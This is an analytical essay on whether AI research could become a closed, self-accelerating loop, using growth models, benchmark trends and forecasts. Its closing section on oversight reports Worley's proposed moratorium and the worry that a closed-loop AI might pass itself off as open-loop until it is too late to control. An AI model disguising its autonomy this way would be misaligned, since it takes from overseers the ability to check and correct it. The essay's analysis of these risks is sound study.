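Current trends will continue only while something keeps driving them, and one driver is growth in computing power. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. That is still fast, but demand may be growing faster. Todd noted in spring 2026 that the price of renting chips had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling about 30% a year.

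Better methods seem to contribute more. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that a given level of capability takes about a sixth as much computing a year later. If the computing power used for training grew in line with chip sales, the two together would give

$$2.5 \times 6 = 15$$

times as much effective computing power each year. Growth multiplies, so the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms, and methods then account for about two thirds of it. This falls within the range of 60% to 80% that *My picture of the present in AI* gives for the share of progress due to algorithms.

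Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed this in December 2026, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), this figure includes reinforcement learning, though a commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more.

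Kaplan's evidence includes *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. If larger and better first stages explained most of the progress, capability would rise as loss fell. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

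| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below o1 and o3, which are reasoning models. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. So a good part of recent progress came after the first stage of training, and much of that later training is a loop.

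This matters for closed-loop AI because AI systems can help find better methods but can't yet build chip factories. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish expects that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

Two findings complicate McCandlish's conclusion. The first is that "better methods" often means better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public training recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models 3.7 times. If the two effects multiply, training became 44 times as efficient in six years, or a little under twice as efficient each year. That is far below Ho and colleagues' figure of sixfold a year, perhaps because the experiment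 covered only small models, public methods and the first stage of training. It matters whether the data gains came from better filters or new sources, because an AI system can write filters for text but can't create a new source of real text in the same way.

The second complication is that finding better methods takes experiments, which need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the model

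$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

If AI triples the effective labour, a company has good reason to triple its research computing too, because otherwise it would have too few chips to test the extra ideas. Progress then triples, but the extra labour alone would have raised it by a factor of only $3^{0.55} \approx 1.8$. Tadepalli concludes that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with METR's guess of 80%. Kaplan also emphasises computing power, calling it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A trend driven by better methods can therefore still slow when chips run short.

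### Exponentials that turn into S-curves

Growth that looks exponential is often the start of an S-curve, which levels off as it nears a limit. Anthropic raises this objection to its own forecast. More computing power and data may not be enough to produce the judgment of a great researcher, in which case the field would need a new idea as important as the Transformer, the design behind all the leading models. Chips, electricity and grid capacity may also run short. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has followed the same curve, which has not yet leveled off.

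*METR Time Horizons* gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. It estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, a company can increase that spending tenfold and raise the total by only 9%. If it already takes half, the same increase makes the whole budget 5.5 times as large. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures by November 2026.

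METR found that an exponential fitted its data on models released from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would accelerate even more sharply. METR doesn't fit an S-curve because there is no sign of slowing, and because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. This is a good argument against the view that progress is already slowing, but because the two curves look alike early on, the data can't rule out a slowdown that begins next year.

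The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the recent acceleration at Anthropic could be a one-off benefit of reasoning training rather than an effect of coding agents. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar factor in late 2025, so it may have gained the same benefit later. Each company sped up once, at different times, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice.

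If AI's help with research gave a one-off benefit, progress continues at the new, faster rate, but there is no reason to expect it to speed up again. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to this help, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence, so outsiders can't settle the matter. Rates of improvement over the next year should help, because they would rise again if better AI kept speeding up AI research, but not if the benefit was one-off.

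The argument from trends depends on whether growth in the horizon slows before AI systems can do the whole job. The horizon doubled about nine times between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-6 Astra. The targets in the first table are between three and 13 doublings beyond Mythos Preview. Growth would have to slow fairly soon to keep AI systems from reaching the easiest target, but the hardest would take more doublings than there have been since GPT-4.

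### Benchmarks and real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how METR's graph has become the most common basis for predictions that AI will soon replace much of human knowledge work. Critics object that the graph's tasks are much tidier than most research. Naam supports this objection with the companies' own data. Extrapolating from benchmarks, Naam estimates that the best model in September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, meaning it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person that long. But OpenAI's figure for its researchers' real work corresponds to a horizon of about 12 minutes, and Google's to about nine.

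That comparison is a little unfair because it sets the best model from any company against the models that OpenAI and Google were using. When Naam matches the models, OpenAI's gap shrinks to 33-fold. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, whereas benchmark designers remove such tasks.

The effect of the gap depends on whether it stays constant. A constant 33-fold gap equals five doublings, so it would delay the dates in the table by 20 months at the recent pace, or by about three years at the older one. METR's follow-up work on other kinds of task supports a constant gap, since it found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels. But Naam reports that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, real work follows a slower trend, and the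 dates in the table don't apply to it. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but this measurement bears most directly on the question.

### Is research judgment a different kind of ability?

Choosing a research question may require an ability that models can't learn from any amount of practice on well-defined tasks. The way models learn gives some support to this view. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as with a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's summary of *MIT Technology Review*. A training loop can collect thousands of results a day from coding problems, but a research direction may take a year to produce one.

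*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a summer 2026 experiment that tested agents on something close to whole research projects. The agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They had to design and run studies to answer them, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents coped with the engineering but did badly at the rest. They used feedback poorly and did not start over when an approach had clearly failed. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was unsurprised that models also did poorly on the open-ended tasks in METR's November update.

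One of Anthropic's two replies is that research taste may be just another skill that models lack for a while and then learn. The company's test of next steps in research sessions gives some evidence of this for small decisions, but hardly any for large ones.

Anthropic also replies that AI research can speed up even if models never acquire good taste. If setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work and Claude does the rest, each researcher can direct far more work. This is plausible, but the loop would not be fully closed, because people would still be choosing the directions.

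### What is the "self" that improves?

The technology writer Salvaggio asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to. Each part of an improvement loop replaces some human judgment with an automatic signal, such as a test result. Such signals exist for only some parts of the work, and a model can't currently produce equally good ones for every level of its own design. Gains on tasks that a program can check therefore don't show that a model is gaining all the other abilities it would need to improve itself.

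Salvaggio also doubts that a closed system would keep finding new ideas. When many agents run at once, they are usually copies of the same model, so they tend to settle on the same tasks and approaches. Salvaggio compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down into noise.

A defender of the argument can accept that there is no single self, because the argument depends on whether the whole system of models, tools, tests and chips can run without people. Whether a system improves itself then depends on where one draws its boundary. Anthropic, including its staff, has been improving itself for years, but Claude alone has not, because people still set its goals and decide which results count. It is more sensible to ask which human signals have been replaced by automatic ones, and how well, and Salvaggio is right to insist on this question in the essay.

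The risk from copies is real but not decisive, because a company can use different models, give agents different instructions, and get information the models lack from experiments and real users. Salvaggio accepts that building this variety into a system is possible, though much harder than running many agents on tasks that a program can grade.

### Who benefits from the story

The companies that report the fastest progress also benefit when people believe in it. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Salvaggio notes the timing, METR's close ties to the industry, and the redaction of the most useful evidence. Salvaggio also says Anthropic commissioned the report, though METR took no payment for it. The claim that most Claude models needed little computing power also suits Anthropic, which presents itself as more efficient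 than its rivals.

Such motives are a reason to discount figures that outsiders can't check, such as staff surveys and an 80% share whose basis is secret. They are a weaker reason to doubt the trends, because METR and Epoch AI can test released models themselves. The incentives also conflict. In the dispute over its warning threshold, for example, Anthropic argued for the lower estimate of its own acceleration, and McCandlish said that publishing the training figures was a competitive disadvantage. Publishing more data would help more than arguing about motives, and Naam credits OpenAI with releasing much better data than Anthropic.

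### Forecasts and how they have fared

Several people have put dates on full automation or something close to it. OpenAI's target is March 2028, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, estimates the end of that year. In spring 2026, Todd expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, within three to four years if existing trends continued and within one to two if they accelerated. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Salvaggio quotes, gave the shortest forecast.

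| Source | What it predicts | When |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best people at AI research | "A couple of months away" |
| Todd, if progress accelerates | AGI and an intelligence explosion | 2027 to 2028 |
| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | Research beyond intern level | March 2028 |
| Clark | Full automation of AI research | End of 2028 |
| *METR Time Horizons* | AGI | Median of three years, so about 2029 |
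| Todd, on existing trends | AGI and an intelligence explosion | 2029 to 2030 |

These are different events, and OpenAI's is a target rather than a forecast. In November 2026, Cotra added that if the acceleration at Anthropic feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz similarly thinks that fully recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. Both estimates depend on how the pace of progress changes once AI does most of the research, which can't be inferred from the time-horizon trend.

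None of the dates in the table has arrived, but some forecasts of the time horizon can already be checked. Those that predicted fast growth in 2025 were much too high. Greenblatt had seen fairly compelling reasons to expect an eight-hour horizon by August of that year. GPT-5's was two hours and 17 minutes, and models passed eight hours about six months later than he had expected. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid automation, included a curve that reached four hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2025. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes at that reliability. Claude Opus 4.6 was still at about an hour in February 2026.

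A cautious forecast of AI progress in 2026 proved too low. In mid-January, Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year AI could complete tasks that take a person 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By early March, Cotra had written *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. By November, GPT-6 Astra had reached about 40 hours. Anthropic's mid-2026 statement that tasks taking a person days could come within range that year was closer.

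Whether AI progress is ahead of or behind the *AI 2027* scenario depends on the measure. Mowshowitz reads METR's November report as putting the acceleration of research several months ahead of the scenario. In the same month, Naam found the scenario's time horizons more than 100 times too long for real work at OpenAI and Google. Both comparisons can be correct, because AI can speed up research a good deal while people still break the work into short pieces and check the results.

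Forecasts of the time horizon have mostly been off by months. That record is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts of full automation are, because those also require judging what time horizon would be enough, at what reliability and on what kind of work. Many of the forecasts also start from the same METR data, so they are not independent evidence. Forecasters can now measure how fast AI is improving far better than I. J. Good could in 1965, but they have no measurement of how much improvement a closed loop needs.

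## Would a closed loop keep accelerating or run into limits?

Forecasts of explosive AI progress claim both that the loop can close, with AI systems designing and training their successors without people, and that progress then keeps speeding up. Either claim can be true without the other. If each model took a year to build a successor that was 10% better, the loop would be closed, but progress would continue at a steady rate. Progress can also speed up while people still do much of the work, as the blog Planned Obsolescence argued in the GPT-4 era. Each generation of models takes over a little more of the research, which makes the next generation easier to build, so acceleration can begin long before any system can do all of the work.

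The term "recursive self-improvement" often hides this difference. In July, METR (2026) published a note that shares two authors with *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The two economists found that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for research without people or for growth that is faster than exponential. They prefer to ask whether the feedback is strong enough for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI speeds up progress even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay the same. Evidence of weaker feedback doesn't establish that it is. Liu and colleagues point out that a system may get better at improving itself for a few generations without going on to accelerate.

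### Feedback gain

Suppose that people make an improvement worth one point, and that the improved system then finds a further improvement $k$ times as large, which leads to another $k$ times as large as that, and so on. The total is

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

as long as $k$ is below 1. With $k = 0.5$ the total is 2, and with $k = 0.9$ it is 10. A loop of this kind multiplies whatever people contribute, but it fades out if they stop contributing. If $k$ is 1 or more, the total has no limit. At exactly 1, every round adds as much as the one before, and above 1 every round adds more.

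Small differences in $k$ matter a great deal when $k$ is near 1. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total from 2 to 2.2, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the total from 10 to 20. A rough measurement of $k$ may therefore not be enough to tell a modest benefit from an enormous one.

The formula holds $k$ constant, although improvements may get harder to find, and it measures time in rounds rather than months.

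### The standard growth model

Economists have a model of research that deals with the first omission. Let $A$ be the level of AI software and $R$ the research effort. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) measures how much extra progress comes from extra effort. If doubling the effort doubled the speed of progress, $\lambda$ would be 1. It is usually lower, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If $\beta = 1$, the same effort produces half the percentage growth once the software is twice as good. Economists call the duplication "stepping on toes" and the growing difficulty of finding ideas "fishing out" (Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

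While people do the research, $R$ grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does the research, $R$ rises with $A$, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. Replacing $R$ with a multiple of $A$ gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

The left-hand side is the percentage growth rate. It rises as the software improves if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if $\lambda$ is smaller. In the last case, AI still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year.

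The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ acts as the feedback gain. Each doubling of the total research effort so far produces $r$ doublings of the software, which then supplies the effort for the next round. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published estimates of $r$ with a new one.

| Evidence used | Central estimate of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
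| Efficiency of language models (Tadepalli's estimate) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the five ranges lies entirely above 1. The evidence therefore leans towards acceleration but is far from establishing it.

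*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how fast progress could become. It averages estimates from three areas of AI research, which gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. With these values, each doubling of the software multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39} \approx 1.31$, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. The calculation assumes that AI already does all the research, that the exponents stay the same and that nothing else holds progress back.

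A $\lambda$ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas duplicated work should keep $\lambda$ at or below 1. This may be because computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so the estimates attribute progress from chips to people. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make $r$ look too high. The pace of acceleration also depends on the size of the exponents, not only on their ratio. Halving both would leave $r$ unchanged, but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast.

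Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates cover only the first stage of training and leave out later training and better tools. They also ignore the possibility that one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, which would mean smarter AI adds more than the model allows. Past researchers are also hard to count, so some estimates use the number of people who published papers in a field instead. Economists have tested such models mainly on industries that grew by a few percent a year, so nobody knows whether the models hold at the speeds a closed loop might reach.

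### More researchers or better ones

The standard model treats a large number of weak researchers as equivalent to a few strong ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of research it gets from each chip on those tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If capability doesn't improve, the tasks that still need humans slow overall progress, and the same number of automated researchers has to cover more and more tasks if efficiency doesn't.

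The capability ratio was 3.45, well above 1, and the efficiency ratio was 1.07, barely above it. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. A more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. This suggests that acceleration may depend more on how quickly AI gets cheaper to run than on whether it can do the research.

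### Time around the loop

In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. A large training run today can take three months or more. If every doubling needed a new run, that schedule would be impossible, however good the automated researchers were.

Ord argues that researchers have neglected this delay, although it is pivotal. The standard model lets every improvement help with the next one immediately, and when $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, it predicts infinite progress by a definite date. Ord shows that this can't happen if each trip around the loop takes a fixed amount of time, even if the improvements get bigger on every trip. The time per trip would have to shrink towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without that. If $dA/dt = A \log A$, for example, the growth rate keeps rising forever, but $A$ never becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone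 in the field expects infinite progress. People who use these models think the models fit for a while and then break down, and capability could still rise a great deal before then.

Companies can shorten the loop somewhat by training an existing model further instead of starting again, and by using more efficient methods that allow shorter training runs. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far either approach can go.

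### Recursive criticality

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, put delay and several other practical obstacles into one model. It uses a "reproduction number", like the number of people that each infected person infects in an epidemic:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is the amount by which a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. The *closure*, $\chi$ (chi), is the fraction of this benefit that reaches the next system, after losses such as code that fails its tests or ideas that wait months for approval. The *hardness*, $\sigma$ (sigma), is how much harder research becomes with each gain. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

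Closure and autonomy are different. A company where people quickly check and adopt AI's ideas can have high closure, while an autonomous system has low closure if its ideas usually fail. The loop can therefore amplify itself with people still in it, and removing them doesn't guarantee that it will.

The delay, $\tau$ (tau), limits how fast a gain can grow. Even with unlimited research effort, it can grow by a factor of at most $\mathcal{R}^{1/\tau}$ a year, where $\tau$ is in years. If $\mathcal{R}$ is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the maximum is fourfold a year. Cutting the cycle to three months raises the maximum to sixteenfold. More chips or staff can bring the loop closer to this maximum but can't raise it unless they also shorten the cycle or increase $\mathcal{R}$.

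In Burtsev's main scenarios, closure starts at 0.5 and rises as AI improves, while research gets harder as AI approaches a fixed limit. With $a = 3$ and a starting hardness of 2, $\mathcal{R}$ begins at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 and falls back below 1 well before AI reaches human level. A new scientific idea that raised the limit could start another period of amplification.

| Strength of feedback ($a$) | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
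|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 ($\mathcal{R}$ always below 1) | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

These figures are not forecasts, because Burtsev set the first row to match expert surveys that put AGI around 2050, much later than the forecasts in the previous section, and nobody has measured $a$. Comparing the rows is more informative. In the third row, $\mathcal{R}$ exceeds 1 only briefly and by a few percent, yet superintelligence arrives 71 years sooner than without feedback. Crossing the threshold causes no sudden change in this model, and feedback brings superintelligence forward by 22 years even when $\mathcal{R}$ stays below 1.

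Burtsev also considers several companies that learn from one another. Suppose that a gain at either of two companies leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same company and 0.4 times as large at the other. Neither company's loop would sustain itself alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Someone measuring only one company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

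### Amdahl's law

The simplest argument for a limit comes from computer design. If a fraction $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of research that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. If AI makes 80% of research ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes only 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, the whole would be only five times as fast. Anthropic has seen this effect with code review, and also with ideas and prototypes, which its staff now produce in far greater numbers than the company can pursue.

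The usual reply is that the remaining share will shrink. If it falls from 20% to 2%, the maximum speedup rises from five times to 50. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of AI's time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Three doublings would then reduce 20% to about 1.3%, raising the maximum to nearly 80. But Tadepalli derived the 60% from the lengths of METR's test tasks, which are tidier than real research. If the last 20% consists of choosing projects and judging unclear results, longer time horizons may hardly reduce it.

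Another reply is that Amdahl's law assumes a fixed recipe, in which every piece of research needs the same amount of each kind of work. In reality, a team can partly make up for less careful planning by running more tests. Tadepalli's model includes this through the *elasticity of substitution*, $\epsilon$ (epsilon), which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. With unlimited AI labour, the maximum speedup becomes

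$$\left(\frac{1}{1-p}\right)^{1/(1-\epsilon)}$$

For $p = 0.8$, this is five when $\epsilon$ is zero, which is Amdahl's maximum, and about 62 when $\epsilon$ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli prefers. The law's arithmetic is therefore correct, but its conclusion depends heavily on $\epsilon$, which nobody has measured well for this purpose. The 0.61 comes from a model of the wider economy, not from observing AI researchers.

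### Can better ideas replace experiments?

Automated researchers could become plentiful quickly. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day. A model used about 500,000 tokens on a research task lasting up to eight hours, so those chips could do the daily work of roughly 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's AI. But even the low end, two million, would far outnumber the thousands of researchers now at the leading companies, and these automated researchers would all need chips for their experiments.

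How much a shortage of chips would slow a closed loop depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from data on AI companies' wages and research computing. In their main model, labour and computing power appeared to replace each other easily, so a shortage of chips need not stop the acceleration. Their second model assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Under that assumption, the same data suggested that the two hardly replace each other at all, so extra researchers would achieve little without extra chips. They acknowledge that their data are limited and plan randomised trials.

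More efficient software doesn't let a company run more experiments on the same chips if a useful experiment must be a fixed fraction of the final model's size, say 1%. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train a final model that is effectively twice as large. Experiments then have to double in size too, which uses up the efficiency gain.

The dispute is therefore mainly about how much small experiments reveal about large models. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and more research may improve these predictions. But the Transformer's gains are much larger when models are trained with a lot of computing power, so a company that tested only small models could have underestimated one of the most important ideas in the field.

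The answer could decide whether $r$ is above 1. Tadepalli's separate article on Anthropic, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives researchers' labour a weight of 0.55 and research computing a weight of 0.45. If labour likewise accounts for only 55% of the progress that Chan and colleagues attribute to it, their $\lambda$ of 1.40 falls to 0.77. That is below their $\beta$ of 1.01, so progress with a fixed supply of chips would slow down. This adjustment is rough, but it shows how easily the most favourable estimates could fall below the threshold. The 49% from Tadepalli's simulations leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

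### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that models are already helping to improve themselves but doubts that this will lead to a sudden takeoff. His essay *Lossy self-improvement*, in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that recursive self-improvement requires a loop that is closed, amplifies itself and doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. He argues that friction will undermine all three conditions, so progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect.

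One source of friction is that AI can automate only narrow kinds of research. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. In Lambert's experience, over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. Lambert also recalls that AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of AI models, caused excitement but never changed researchers' jobs.

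Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Like Salvaggio, Lambert expects agents that run on similar models to have similar ideas. The last source of friction is internal politics. People will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of chips, however good the models become.

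These arguments vary in strength. The first fits the evidence that models do much worse when a task has no clear score. The limit on how many tasks a person can invent would disappear if agents could assign work to one another, although the agents might still have similar ideas. The political limit is real but depends on companies' choices, and a company that feared losing a race might give agents a much larger budget. In the growth model's terms, Lambert predicts a low $\lambda$ and a high $\beta$. The published estimates lean slightly the other way, but they come from a period when people did nearly all the research, so they can't show how thousands of similar agents would work together.

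METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed doesn't settle the disagreement either. Lambert expected 2026 to feel like a huge step because companies were improving their whole way of working, but expected that the benefit would not keep growing.

Whether progress is linear also depends on what is measured. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that nobody knows how computing power will translate into ability. *Effective compute* combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software. If each new ability takes several times as much effective compute as the last, exponential growth in effective compute produces only steady growth in abilities. So Lambert could be right about what users notice even if the software is improving faster and faster.

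### Chips, electricity and physical experiments

Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together, these make effective compute grow about 11-fold a year, which they round down to ten. A loop that improves only software affects only algorithmic efficiency. If hardware stopped improving and spending stopped growing, software would have to improve about 2.2 times as fast as it does now to maintain the overall pace ($3^{2.2} \approx 11$). Some of the acceleration from AI may therefore only offset slower growth in hardware.

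Such a slowdown is possible because factories, power stations and grid connections take years to build. Burtsev's model treats this as a limit on which systems a company can run. In Burtsev's example, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI. If companies have only twice what AGI requires when they reach AGI, they have to wait for construction. If they have eight times what AGI requires, the software never reaches the limit.

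AI could also help build hardware faster. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled feedback among several areas of research and the wider economy. Better software helps to design better chips, which run more software, and higher economic output pays for more research in both. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of research in other areas led to a mathematical singularity within six years. This shows that modest feedback from several areas can add up, but the simulation begins with software research already fully automated, and the singularity is the point where the equations break down, not a real event.

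Physical experiments limit some kinds of progress much more than others. An AI system can test a change to a training program in minutes, but, to use Anthropic's example, it can't find out in an afternoon what a drug does over decades of use. AI research could therefore accelerate for years while medicine moves much more slowly. A system could also become extremely good at AI research and other digital work but improve little at anything it can't practise on a computer.

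### What each side expects to see

Chan and colleagues extrapolate that AI will be able to complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. They think that by September 2026 AI had not made research productive enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close. Lambert expects that for a few years AI will automate engineering and routine research without producing the new ideas that a further leap would need. The two economists at METR take a middle position. They find none of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

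| What to measure | If progress keeps accelerating | If limits take over |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency on a fixed set of tasks | Each doubling takes less time than the last | Doubling times stay the same or lengthen |
| Progress at a company with a constant supply of chips | Continues to speed up | Slows until more chips arrive |
| Effect of adding more agents | More agents keep producing useful new results | Agents increasingly repeat one another's work |
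| Work that only people can do | Shrinks quickly, including the choice of projects | Shrinks at first, then stops at judgment and planning |
| Time from an improvement to its use in the next system | Falls from months to weeks | Stays close to the length of a large training run |

A steeper benchmark curve alone would not show whether a closed loop will keep accelerating, because it could come from more chips, a single good idea or a one-off gain from automation. A loop that has only just become self-amplifying would also look much like ordinary fast progress, because the early gains are small. Burtsev therefore recommends measuring whether each gain in AI's research ability is more effective than the last at producing the next one.

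The most useful figure for predicting whether progress keeps accelerating would be the rate at which AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Tadepalli calculates that knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty, compared with 24% for all other inputs combined. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of about ten. Chan and colleagues also want AI companies to report how they divide their research budgets among people, experiments and running AI researchers. If experiments take a growing share while automated researchers wait for chips, computing power is limiting progress.

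## What happens to human oversight as the loop closes?

The faster AI research moves, the less time people have to check it, and a fully closed loop would continue without human checks. Worley argues for open-loop AI on this basis in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, since the people who have to improve such a system can also decide not to. Worley compares a nuclear "dead hand", which retaliates automatically, with a system in which a person makes the final decision to launch and can notice a false alarm.

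### Worley's proposed moratorium

Worley would put a moratorium on autonomous systems that have no person in the loop, especially AI that improves itself or trains other AI. This is meant to prevent runaway scenarios in which people lose the chance to use their judgment. Worley guesses that the rule would make the world perhaps 20% safer, but doesn't say how to calculate this. If that means a fifth less risk, a 10% chance of catastrophe would fall to 8%.

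Worley acknowledges that such a rule would be hard to enforce because the line between open and closed loops is blurry. No system in the physical world is fully open-loop, because its actions can always affect what it later observes. An inspector could separately approve a model that writes programs and another that grades them, and a short script would then connect the two into a closed loop. A rule about retraining would also miss an agent that improves by keeping notes.

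Asked about chatbots without memory, Worley replied that some systems are more closed than others, depending on how much feedback they get and how much they use it. A government could therefore try to minimise feedback instead of banning it. Treating closure as a matter of degree describes the risk better, but a law needs a clear threshold so that companies can tell whether they have crossed it.

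Two of Worley's other objections would apply even if the rule drew a clear line between open-loop and closed-loop AI. A closed-loop AI might pass for an open-loop one until it was too late to control. People will also go on improving open-loop AI, which could become dangerous even with a person approving every step, because reviewers can approve steps they should have stopped.

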